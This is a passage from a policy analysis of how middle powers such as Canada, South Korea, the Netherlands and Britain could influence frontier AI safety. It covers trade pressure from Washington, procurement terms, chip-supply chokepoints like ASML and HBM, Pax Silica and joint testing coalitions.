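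| South Korea | The US raised digital rules in the trade talks of 2025 | In November 2025 South Korea promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies |

Canada gave in to US pressure fastest and is also the most exposed to it. The United States buys about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports, compared with about a fifth of the goods the EU exports to non-members. A Canadian AI law that an American developer disliked would therefore be much easier for the US government to stop than a European one.

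None of the outcomes in the table involved repealing an AI safety duty. South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026, two months after the country made its promise to Washington. An American developer could still invoke that promise and argue that the act's strictest duties discriminate because they can so far apply only to foreign companies, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. Small fines and a grace period have given developers little reason to make that argument yet.

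Washington has other ways to apply pressure. Brookings expects it might respond to a joint effort by middle powers with licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, or tariffs under Section 232, which permits them on national security grounds. Military allies would also have to consider their security ties. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. According to the draft, membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Washington may never have sent the letter. China's rival organisation was probably the target, but the wording was broad enough to discourage allies from making their own arrangements with each other.

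American politics may be moving in the EU's favour. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, EU leaders renewed their push for global AI rules after voters' worries about AI and data centres helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress in November 2026. But the president directs much of trade policy, and Trump remains in office until January 2029.

### Leicht's case against regulating developers from abroad

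In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht urges safety campaigners to stop trying to influence American developers through other countries' laws. Trade pressure is central to his argument.

He argues that such laws regulate how a company develops its models if the market is too valuable to leave and a separate product is impractical, even though campaigners may say the laws only set conditions for selling a model. He therefore accepts the reasoning behind the Brussels effect, but he doubts whether governments can keep such a rule in force once it becomes expensive.

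Leicht then argues that the main attempt, the EU's AI Act, is faltering. He calls it unpopular, repeatedly delayed and based on what people believed about AI in 2023. He concedes that these faults apply least to the rules for general-purpose models, which are the ones that cover frontier developers. He also considers the safety chapter of the Code of Practice a "very effective implementation tool". The EU did not postpone the general-purpose rules in 2026, and the AI Office used its new powers within a month of receiving them.

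His next premise is that enforcement will collapse once it begins to hurt a developer, because the developer can seek help from the US administration and use its own economic weight. This is the best part of his case. It fits what happened to Canada's digital tax, and in the invented example lobbying was the cheapest response to a €300 million safeguard. It fits the EU less well, since the Commission fined Google eleven days after Trump's threat. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be a mild test of the premise compared with an order to withdraw a popular model.

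Leicht also doubts that the EU's rules add much to SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The overlap may be large for an American, but SB 53 is less useful to a European regulator, because Californian officials have no duty to share what they learn with Paris or Brussels, and Congress could override the law. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others (2026), which found that the two laws define the relevant harms differently. Both laws, however, lack a general duty to report near misses.

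He also thinks rules from abroad work best when few politicians notice them, because officials can build compliance systems before anyone objects. The GDPR had that advantage, but presidents now pay attention to AI, and each new rule meets opposition sooner. He is right that AI gets more attention, but this does not necessarily favour developers. The November election suggests that some American voters want more control over AI companies, although they may prefer that their own government exercise it.

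The last step in the argument is that foreign regulation does harm. It lets American opponents describe safety as a European idea, which makes treaties harder to agree. At home, it uses up a middle power's limited leverage on benefits shared by the whole world, and loses campaigners the trust they need to influence national strategy. Campaigners also have too few skilled people to do everything. Leicht would have them work on defences against misuse and on protecting workers and public finances if AI moves income to American companies. Leicht and Ball similarly recommend that governments compete on adoption.

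Much of this is his judgement of the political mood, and he offers little evidence that a European rule has ever lost the safety cause an American vote. British ministers' fear of losing access does support his view that governments see frontier regulation as a national sacrifice.

Schwab and colleagues do not try to refute him outright. They accept that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories, and they treat whether to legislate as a separate question from their study of existing rules. Their main answer is that nobody could yet judge the sceptical case, because earlier inventories listed laws without recording what duties they imposed, on whom, and how binding they were. One widely cited count of AI bills covers only eleven of their twenty jurisdictions.

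Their results partly support both sides. Most middle powers have hardly tried the approach that Leicht says has failed. But these countries had good reason to worry about foreign models and still passed very little binding law, which is roughly what he would predict. Schwab and colleagues also argue that duties at the development and deployment stages cannot easily replace each other.

Leicht's argument is convincing for rules that would force an expensive change on developers, particularly if a country as exposed as Canada passed them alone. It is much weaker for a duty to report incidents or hand over test results. If compliance cost €5 million a year, a developer would have little reason to spend €10 million fighting the duty and lose some goodwill in Washington. Middle powers can therefore probably use market rules to get information from developers. Only the EU has much chance of getting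 developers to change their models, and it has not yet shown that it can.

### Conditions on public purchases

A government that will not regulate AI can still set terms when it buys AI services. A ministry could require a developer to share its test results with the national safety institute, report incidents within a fixed time and give notice before it withdraws a service. Japan's purchasing rules for generative AI already include safety checks. Such terms need no new law, and a foreign government is less likely to object to them than to a law covering the whole market.

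Procurement conditions are easier to refuse than market-wide rules, because a company that rejects them loses the contract but can still sell to everyone else in the country. The company may also produce a special version for the government, which would leave ordinary customers no safer. Conditions on the model itself, such as testing before release, are therefore more useful than conditions on the government's version.

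Brookings wants governments to go further and make binding promises to buy from one another's suppliers. It suggests starting with hospitals, power grids, water systems and railways, where customers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Guaranteed orders would give those suppliers income they could borrow against, and data from real use. The main aim is an alternative to American and Chinese systems, but having one would also let a ministry refuse a developer that will not share its test results.

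The push for adoption can weaken a government's bargaining power with suppliers. South Korea has told public bodies to consider AI products first, which makes it harder for officials to walk away from a supplier. Once a hospital has rebuilt its work around one model, changing supplier may cost more than the contract is worth. A government has the most bargaining power before that happens, so it should settle safety terms in the first contract rather than at renewal.

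## What control of chips, machines and materials can achieve

Middle powers hold several chokepoints in the AI supply chain, which are steps with so few suppliers that withholding their products would delay everyone downstream. A government whose companies make something that every advanced AI chip requires could in principle delay all the frontier developers at once, whereas a government that buys AI services can refuse only one contract. These chokepoints are among the few parts of AI in which the United States depends on its allies.

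### From chip design to data centre

Nvidia, a US company, designs most AI processors and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. TSMC starts with wafers, thin discs of silicon, and coats them with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Japanese companies make about half the world's wafers and most of its photoresist.

A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose very short wavelength allows finer patterns. Chatham House notes that the Dutch company ASML is their only supplier. Glass absorbs this light, so the machines use extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. ASML also dominates the market for the next best type, immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and a film of water that sharpens the image.

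After months of printing and etching, TSMC packages the finished processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory. Other companies build the packaged chips into servers, and American firms buy most of these servers for their data centres.

The shares in this table are approximate. The times are rough estimates of how long a capable rival with plenty of money would need.

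| Product | Main suppliers | Share of world supply | Time to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Ten years or more |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany) | 100% | Ten years or more |
| Advanced photoresist | Several Japanese companies | About 90% | One to three years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | About 80% in 2025 | Two to four years |

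ASML itself needed about two decades to turn EUV research into a machine factories could rely on. Memory would take less time because a third company, Micron in the United States, already makes it and would mainly need more factories.

### What makes a chokepoint usable

A large market share gives a state leverage only under certain conditions:

- customers cannot quickly find a substitute
- the state can control what the company sells
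- the state can bear the lost sales and any retaliation
- the other side believes the threat

An embargo on new ASML EUV machines would work slowly, even though nobody could replace them soon, because the machines already in Taiwanese, South Korean and American factories would keep printing chips. Withholding repairs and spare parts would hurt chipmakers sooner. ASML (2026) reported second-quarter sales of €2.8 billion from servicing installed machines, 30 percent of its total.

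The Dutch state has strong legal control over these exports. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) requires a minister's licence to export the listed chipmaking equipment anywhere outside the EU. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, or withdraw it for reasons of foreign and security policy. The system costs little to run because only about 20 applications are expected a year.

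The Netherlands shares control of EUV machines with the United States. ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego, and Brookings notes that American export rules already apply to some foreign chipmaking equipment that contains American technology. If the Dutch government cut off American chipmakers, the US government could cut off ASML's supply of light sources, which every EUV machine needs.

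An embargo aimed at American AI would also be very expensive. ASML expects sales of €43 billion to €45 billion in 2026. According to a Dutch MP's question in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), a parliamentary record, the company expected about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. That leaves roughly €35 billion from everywhere else, mainly the factories that supply American AI companies. The embargo would therefore put about four times as much revenue at risk as a complete ban on sales to China.

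If the Netherlands withheld ASML's machines in a dispute over an AI developer's safety tests, it would first hurt chipmakers such as TSMC and all their other customers, because ASML sells to chipmakers rather than to OpenAI or Anthropic. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for much of its defence, so American officials would have good reason to think the threat was a bluff.

South Korea could apply pressure faster by withholding its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because Nvidia cannot finish an AI processor without HBM. Micron made only about a fifth of the world's HBM in 2025 and could not quickly replace South Korea's supply. The South Korean government can restrict exports of sensitive technology, but SK Hynix and Samsung are private companies that would fight hard to keep their best customers. Chips also bring in more than a fifth of the country's export earnings. South Korea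 is counting on the 260,000 GPUs that Nvidia agreed in 2025 to supply, and Nvidia or the US government could hold these back in return.

South Korean diplomacy makes an ultimatum even less likely. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes South Korea as one of several states that delay commitments and align selectively to keep their options open with both the United States and China. Because South Korea benefits from this ambiguity, it has little reason to threaten either country openly.

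Both countries could delay American AI, but neither could easily bear the consequences, so their positions are more useful as a deterrent. An American official who wanted to cut South Korea off from frontier models would have to consider how that might affect the supply of memory, even if no South Korean official had mentioned it.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of this deterrent depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment describe four possible worlds, based on how fast the frontier advances and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning how much better the leading systems are than models anyone can get free or cheaply.

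| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, huge amounts of compute produce dramatic gains, and the leading companies find ways to stop rivals from copying their models. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls, and the gap between American and Chinese systems grows. Washington then has the means and the motive to keep the best models for itself and a few favoured partners. Winter-Levy sees early signs of this in June 2026, when the government cut off Anthropic's foreign users and temporarily stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

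In that world, the best option for some middle powers is to hold a place in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. Winter-Levy considers such positions valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing. If the best models are only slightly better than cheap ones, a country that loses access to them can switch with little loss, so it needs less leverage.

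The evidence from 2026 on how much access to frontier models matters is mixed. AISI's estimates for cyber capabilities suggest very fast progress, while Brookings describes Chinese open models as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain. The advantage of frontier models over open ones is probably small for routine office work and large for finding software flaws before criminals do. Losing access to frontier models would therefore hurt a country's security agencies and banks most.

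Fast AI progress also makes some chokepoints less useful. If an embargo on new lithography machines took a year to reduce the supply of chips, developers could release several generations of models before the shortage affected them. Withholding memory or machine servicing would work better in that case.

Winter-Levy is mainly concerned with keeping access to models rather than making them safer. A state could try to use the same chokepoint for both aims. But losing access would immediately hurt its economy, so the United States is more likely to believe that the state would risk a trade war over access than over a developer's testing methods.

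### The Dutch export restrictions

The Netherlands has repeatedly restricted its exports of chipmaking machines, so its record is a good test of whether a state has used a chokepoint for AI safety. Fortune (2024) traces the block on EUV sales to China to American rules of 2019. In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the government would also control the most advanced immersion machines. Her letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), gave three aims for the country's controls on chip technology:

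- preventing Dutch goods from contributing to unwanted uses, such as military use or weapons of mass destruction
- avoiding unwanted strategic dependence in the long term
- preserving Dutch technological leadership

The explanation attached to the Dutch export control rule of June 2023 focuses on advanced weapons. When the government extended the controls to more machines in September 2024, the new minister said she had made the decision "for reasons of security" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024).

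None of these aims is AI safety in the sense of the Bletchley declaration. The mention of weapons of mass destruction comes closest, because governments also fear that AI models will help people make such weapons. But the Dutch were concerned that a foreign army might use the chips in its weapons, so under the rule exporters must state who will receive a machine and what for, but nobody has to test a model.

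The restrictions also followed American policy. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the Dutch and Japanese curbs as partly a response to pressure from Washington. The Dutch government says it acts on its own assessment of national security, treats all countries alike and judges every application separately. Both accounts may be partly true, since the Dutch and American governments share many worries about China's armed forces.

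Limiting Chinese developers' compute may have affected safety indirectly. A larger American lead could give companies time to be careful, or help them go faster. The restrictions did not require any developer to do either. There is no public record of a government withholding chips, machines or materials to make a developer test a model or delay its release.

A Dutch minister might be able to attach an AI safety condition to export licences for chipmaking machines. EU law allows a member state to add its own export controls for human rights or public security, including the prevention of terrorism. The minister could argue that a model able to help terrorists threatens public security, and license the sale of a machine to a chipmaker such as TSMC only if the company promised to limit its supply to customers who reported their largest training runs. However, the 2023 Dutch rule on these exports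 envisages conditions mainly to make sure that a machine arrives and that its owner uses it as stated. A safety condition would stretch this purpose considerably and would rely on the chipmaker to police its own customers.

The Dutch government may also lose some of its control over exports of chipmaking machines. In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties proposed the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American curbs on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Dutch rules still let ASML sell immersion machines to part of the Chinese market. The bill would ban all such sales, according to van Gerven (2026) in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with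 expanded export curbs*.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, took the unusual step of lobbying Congress in person in June over a proposed U.S. law affecting ASML. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that he was due back in Washington in December for more talks. Supporters hoped to pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill. One Democratic senator thought it too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027. If it passes, the Netherlands will have less to bargain with, because it cannot offer or withhold sales that Washington has already forbidden.

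### Pax Silica

Many of the states that control chokepoints now belong to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, which covers minerals, chips, energy and computing. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands and Germany joined in June 2026, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026). Paraguay joined on 23 October, offering minerals and hydroelectric power, and was the 26th signatory according to Prokerala's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026).

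The EU joined Pax Silica after an argument with France. On 27 March member states failed to let the European Commission open talks with Washington because France would have voted against it (Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*). French critics thought the group was an attempt to colonise Europe and contradicted the EU's plan to depend less on foreign technology (The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*). France denied that it stood alone, telling Agence Europe that seven other countries also wanted clarification and objected to the American refusal to negotiate (*Pax Silica and semi-conductors*, 2026).

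The Commission then gave guarantees about how the group would work and what role member states would have. Member states' representatives approved EU participation on 3 June without discussion, and the Commission signed on 25 June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents international cooperation as a way to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. This is reasonable for chips, which no European country can make without foreign suppliers, but France had good reason to ask who would set the terms of that cooperation.

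Pax Silica has little to offer AI safety so far. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that by June, 35 countries had signed a separate AI statement committing them to growth-friendly policies over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, wants people to appreciate that "there's no ceiling to technology" (IANS, *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026)). A member that withheld memory chips or machines from American companies over a safety dispute would be acting against the group's purpose.

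Membership helps against Chinese pressure, and Brookings advises middle powers to use it for that. But it has given the Netherlands less protection against American pressure. In July, weeks after the Dutch joined, American legislators moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### New chip firms and data centres as leverage

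Britain has no equivalent of ASML and hopes that its £1.1 billion hardware plan will help to produce one. It aims to win 5 percent of the world market for AI chips, which would be a commercial success but would not create a chokepoint, because customers could buy from the companies with the other 95 percent. To create one, Britain would need to make a component that nobody else could. Winter-Levy cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a successful bet, but Taiwan took decades to become indispensable.

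Britain would also have to keep control of any company that succeeded. Chatham House calls the 2014 sale of DeepMind to Google for over $500 million a major strategic loss. It recommends that governments concentrate on one or two specialities and give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers. Britain has had such a power since 2022, but using it often would discourage the foreign investors its chip start-ups depend on.

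Data centres could give a country leverage sooner. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers let frontier companies build secure data centres on their territory in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. It thinks the companies would gain too, because capacity abroad would give them more bargaining power with the US government. The United Arab Emirates has already made a bargain of this kind. According to Chatham House, the country used its capital, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of very large data centres, and gained access to advanced models.

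A government that hosts a data centre can deal with the developer more directly than one that imposes a lithography embargo. If the country has spare electricity, it can offer a scarce resource, and it controls the permits and the grid connection. If a company trained a frontier model there, the host could also claim a role under the Bletchley promises, which covered only models developed within a government's own country. It could make the power connection conditional on testing by its safety institute and prompt reporting of accidents.

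Before construction starts, a company can take its data centre to another country. Afterwards it cannot move the building, so the state has more power over it, but threatening to cut off the electricity would frighten other investors. The company can also retaliate slowly by not replacing its chips when they become obsolete. Safety terms therefore belong in the first contract, as they do with public purchases. The American government could still override them by refusing to license the next shipment of Nvidia processors.

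In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) attacks proposals for Europe to offer American cloud companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in exchange for access to models. She calls closer integration with American laboratories "a recipe for further capture". Her criticism fits many existing projects. France and Canada have welcomed large foreign data centres, and the published promises concern investment, jobs, power prices and water rather than models. A host that subsidised a data centre without getting enforceable rights would become more dependent and gain little leverage. Her argument is weaker where the state has scarce electricity to sell and can insist on terms before it signs.

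### Retaliation and lost sales

Brookings opposes any use of supply-chain positions to apply pressure. It expects that even describing them that way would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid, and it would rather treat mutual dependence as a reason for everyone to show restraint. This is persuasive about public threats, given how much these countries need American chips, models and military help. It is less persuasive about modest requests, because a government can ask for test results during a supply negotiation without threatening to stop the supply.

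China can retaliate too. In June 2026, SEMI Europe reported that China had tightened restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that makers of chips and optical equipment need. A middle power that restricted sales to China for safety reasons might lose access to Chinese materials as well as customers.

Lost sales are the other main objection. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the American bill puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk. The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026) reports that the Chinese share of ASML's machine sales fell from 36 percent to 19 percent in a single quarter, yet in July the company raised its forecast for the year. Strong demand from chipmakers elsewhere made this possible. In a weaker market, the same fall could have led to cuts in jobs and research.

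Restrictions can also destroy the chokepoint. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales will only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Japan's experience supports him. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export licensing for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The factories kept running, and the South Korean government paid domestic companies to develop substitutes. By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, South Korea was buying far less Japanese hydrogen fluoride, one of the three chemicals.

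These costs make an embargo a poor way to obtain something as modest as a safety test. Memory contracts offer a more practical opportunity, because some AI developers now negotiate directly with suppliers. In October 2025, OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix to secure memory for Stargate. South Korea's president met OpenAI's chief executive the same day and could have asked him to give the country's safety institute early access to its models, without threatening to withhold chips.

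## What middle powers can do together

A middle power that makes a demand alone is easy to refuse. Britain, Canada and South Korea are each a small market for an American developer, and each has reason to fear retaliation from Washington. Together they would be a larger market, could share the cost of testing and would be harder to punish. They have talked a great deal about acting together since June 2026, when the US order cut all of them off from Anthropic's best models on the same day.

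### What joint action adds and what undoes it

The hypothetical developer in the earlier example would lose €300 million a year by adding a safeguard to the one model it sells worldwide. Suppose four middle powers each bring it €200 million a year in profit, and a separate version for those countries would cost more than €300 million. If only one country demands the safeguard, the company saves money by leaving that market, but if all four do, leaving would cost it €800 million a year, so it complies.

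| Countries that keep the rule | Cost of leaving them all | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|
| Four | €800m | Comply everywhere |
| Three | €600m | Comply everywhere |
| Two | €400m | Comply everywhere |
| One | €200m | Leave |

Because the rule survives if one or two of the four countries drop out, each is tempted to free ride. A government that quits can tell Washington that it has no such rule, while its citizens still get the safer model. If three governments quit, the company leaves the fourth country and removes the safeguard everywhere. The four could prevent free riding by agreeing in advance that the rule lapses for everyone when any member quits, but Washington would then have to win over only one government to end the rule.

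Sharing the cost of testing is simpler. Canada's AI safety institute launched with an annual budget about a tenth the size of the UK AISI's, so ten governments each paying that much could fund one institute of AISI's size. If each government funded its own, the result would probably be ten small institutes repeating the same basic tests.

The United States would find it harder to retaliate against a group, because tariffs on Canada, Japan, Britain and the EU at once would raise prices for far more Americans than tariffs on Canada alone. This protection works only if the members support each other. In 2025 Britain and Canada each faced American pressure alone over their digital services taxes, and Canada gave in within two days.

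Support for national companies also divides governments. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), notes that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's rules for foundation models, citing competitiveness. Both had a domestic developer to protect. The United States can also offer any one country chips or early access to models, which the other middle powers cannot match.

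### Joint testing and shared evidence

The governments that backed a network of safety institutes at Seoul launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names, and doing the same here probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. The new name is also accurate, since the members compare measurement methods and have no power over companies.

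The network has had little money of its own. At the launch, governments and foundations pledged just over $11 million, less than two months of AISI's current budget, for research on AI-generated content. In the first joint exercise, several institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download. They found that small differences in set-up changed the scores, which matters if countries are to rely on each other's results. Joint tests of unreleased models would be more valuable but would need the developers' consent.

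Britain has tried to build a smaller group around AISI. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced in April that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada, among others. Other governments were keen to learn from AISI because of its tests of Mythos. Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' next meeting, in July. Kendall announced no joint budget, and she stressed that the plan should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

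On 30 November Burnham went further and opened AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to the UK government. If this leads to joint tests, the partners could ask developers as a group for access to unreleased models. A developer that refused would disappoint several governments that buy AI. But giving access would mean trusting all the partners with an unreleased model, so the group should probably start small.

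Shared evidence costs much less than shared testing. At Bletchley, governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which plays roughly the role for AI that the UN's climate panel plays for global warming. The first full edition was published in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that more than 100 experts wrote the second edition and found gaps in risk management that could lead to harm as AI improves. The experts review published research and do not recommend policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can accept the same account of the risks. Even so, the United States backed the first edition but not the second.

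Agreement on the facts is useful because, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, governments cannot negotiate limits while they dispute how large the risks are. But an annual review is slow for this subject, and Bengio's team issued two shorter updates in autumn 2025. Neither the report nor the updates can include faults that developers have kept to themselves. The institutes sometimes know about such faults, so the report would improve if they could share more of what they find.

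### A multinational frontier model

Some researchers want middle powers to build a frontier model together. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI website that does not represent the OECD's own view, argues that countries would save money by sharing the training, because it costs the same however many people later use the model. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country could pay for its own use and keep control of sensitive work.

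The essay gives no total budget for the project. These figures give an idea of the scale.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training one leading model, late 2025 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Training one within a few years, as projected in 2025 | Several billion dollars |
| EU commitment to AI computing | Over €20bn (about $23bn) |
| Capital spending by five American technology companies in 2026 | Over $700bn expected |

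If a training run cost $3 billion and ten countries split the cost equally, each would pay $300 million, much less than Canada has promised Cohere. But a frontier developer also needs computing power for experiments, highly paid staff and, within months, a better model. The EU's whole commitment equals about 12 days of the five companies' capital spending. That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because much of the American money pays for serving customers rather than training models. But the gap is widening. The essay put American companies' announced AI investments at more than $300 billion for 2025, less than half the amount Brookings expects for 2026, though the two totals cover slightly different things.

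The partners would start with few chips. According to the essay, in October 2025 the United States had nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, China had 15 percent and Europe had 5 percent. More computing power is on the way, including five European "gigafactories" with over 100,000 specialised chips each, due by 2027. The partners' position is stronger in talent, according to the essay, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. However, that figure includes people born in Canada or France who now work in California, and the project would have to persuade them to leave.

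Computers in several countries could train one model by federated learning. Each site trains a copy on its own data and sends the others only the changes to the model, so the data need not cross a border. France's national supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are working together on such methods. Links between distant sites are much slower than those inside one data centre, which makes the technique hard to use for the largest models. Most of the chips would also come from Nvidia, so the US government could still restrict the supply.

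The essay offers Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as proof that countries can share large projects. It also mentions ITER, the international fusion experiment, a less encouraging example. In 2024 ITER's managers moved the start of research to 2034, and a frontier AI model would fall behind during a delay like that. The essay acknowledges that an AI project would need faster decisions than some earlier projects.

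Canada has shown the most interest in building AI jointly. In June it announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies, according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026). In the autumn a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU to outline a "Middle Power Charter" at their summit in Montreal. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026), written just before the summit, proposes adding an AI alliance that Japan, South Korea and Australia could also join. Each member would keep enough computing power and models of its own to run essential services. The members would share larger facilities and research, and common standards would let a business move from one trusted supplier to another.

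Tapscott doesn't estimate what the alliance would cost, but his design is more realistic than a single laboratory because a member could carry on if the others left. But it requires members to treat one another's companies as partners. Under the computing subsidies that Canada announced a month after he wrote, a French provider with a Canadian subsidiary would get no better terms than Amazon. Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan also have AI companies to promote, and the heads of companies from all five attended the G7 summit in June. A joint laboratory would compete with these companies for chips, researchers and public contracts.

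### Whether another frontier developer would reduce risk

A public laboratory could give its members' safety institutes access from the start of training, which AISI does not get from private developers. The promises made at Bletchley to test models "developed within their countries" would finally apply to an important model. The essay also predicts that a multinational project would put reliability and auditing ahead of beating every rival on benchmarks, and it could publish safety research that a company would keep to itself. Members could also regulate American developers with less risk, because losing access to American models would harm them less.

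But another serious competitor would give the existing developers a reason to hurry. Governments that had spent billions on catching up would want results before the next election. The same governments would own, test and regulate the model. Spies and criminals would have one more developer to steal from. AISI's July incident also showed that public ownership does not guarantee careful work.

Openness could add the most risk. Tapscott wants the alliance to support open models, which anyone can inspect and adapt, though he admits they are not automatically safe. Publishing a model well behind the leading ones adds little danger, because similar models are already available. But criminals could remove the safeguards from an open model that matched Mythos at finding software flaws, and nobody could recall it.

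A joint model about a year behind the leaders is therefore easier to defend than an attempt to overtake them. It could keep hospitals and ministries running during a cut-off, and it would put little pressure on other developers. Its owners would learn less from it about the newest dangers, and would still need access to American models to study them. If the members did aim for the frontier, they should agree beforehand that testers from a country that does not host the laboratory can block a release.

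### A safety coalition and red lines

On 16 June 2026, four days after the US order, AI policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss Bengio's report. According to BetaKit, many of them wanted middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to create an authority over AI companies that was independent of the United States and China. The proposed coalition did not yet have members, money or a text. One adviser complained that there had been little follow-up to Mark Carney's speech at Davos earlier in the year, in which he urged middle powers to work together.

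The same adviser thought that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacks the chips to make anyone listen. Another participant, who had recently visited California, reported that people at several leading developers distrusted the US government and wanted middle powers to act. The meeting's rules prevented BetaKit from naming the speakers. Staff worried enough to talk to a visiting campaigner may not be typical of their colleagues, but those who want outside rules could help a coalition write rules that work.

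Campaigners want such a coalition to demand red lines, which are limits that governments agree nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month until that deadline, governments are still discussing general principles. Tapscott suggests limits on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or help people develop biological weapons.

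These two limits would need different kinds of enforcement. The nuclear limit binds armed forces, which rarely let outsiders check their systems. The biological limit can bind a developer, but only if governments specify how much help is too much, who measures it and what happens to a model that fails. Few existing evaluation rules specify these things, despite the plans ministers made at Seoul. Middle powers could agree on a common threshold and test without waiting for a treaty, then refuse to buy any model that failed. This would give the developer a commercial reason to fix the problem, though it would not stop the model's release in the United States.

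### The US-led coalition discussed at Évian

The day after the Ottawa meeting, G7 leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives in Évian, France. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which relies on anonymous sources quoted by CNBC, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to shape international rules. Amodei wanted it to cover access to frontier models, a chip trade that excluded China, and defence against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing and provide impartial analysis of risks.

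Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead the coalition, which does not fit easily with his other remarks that week. Chan reports that Carney took the Anthropic order as a reason to "build out and diversify", and said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". He may want American models now and alternatives later, which would be sensible. But a government that hopes for favourable access from Washington is poorly placed to lead the independent coalition that people in Ottawa had discussed the day before.

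The lunch produced no binding commitments. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the leaders did agree, in the summit's texts, to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" in assessing AI models. They also asked an existing group of cyber experts to exchange more information about frontier models. Bitter mentions reports of a "trusted partner" programme as the basis for the coalition. Emmanuel Macron expected wider access to American models within weeks.

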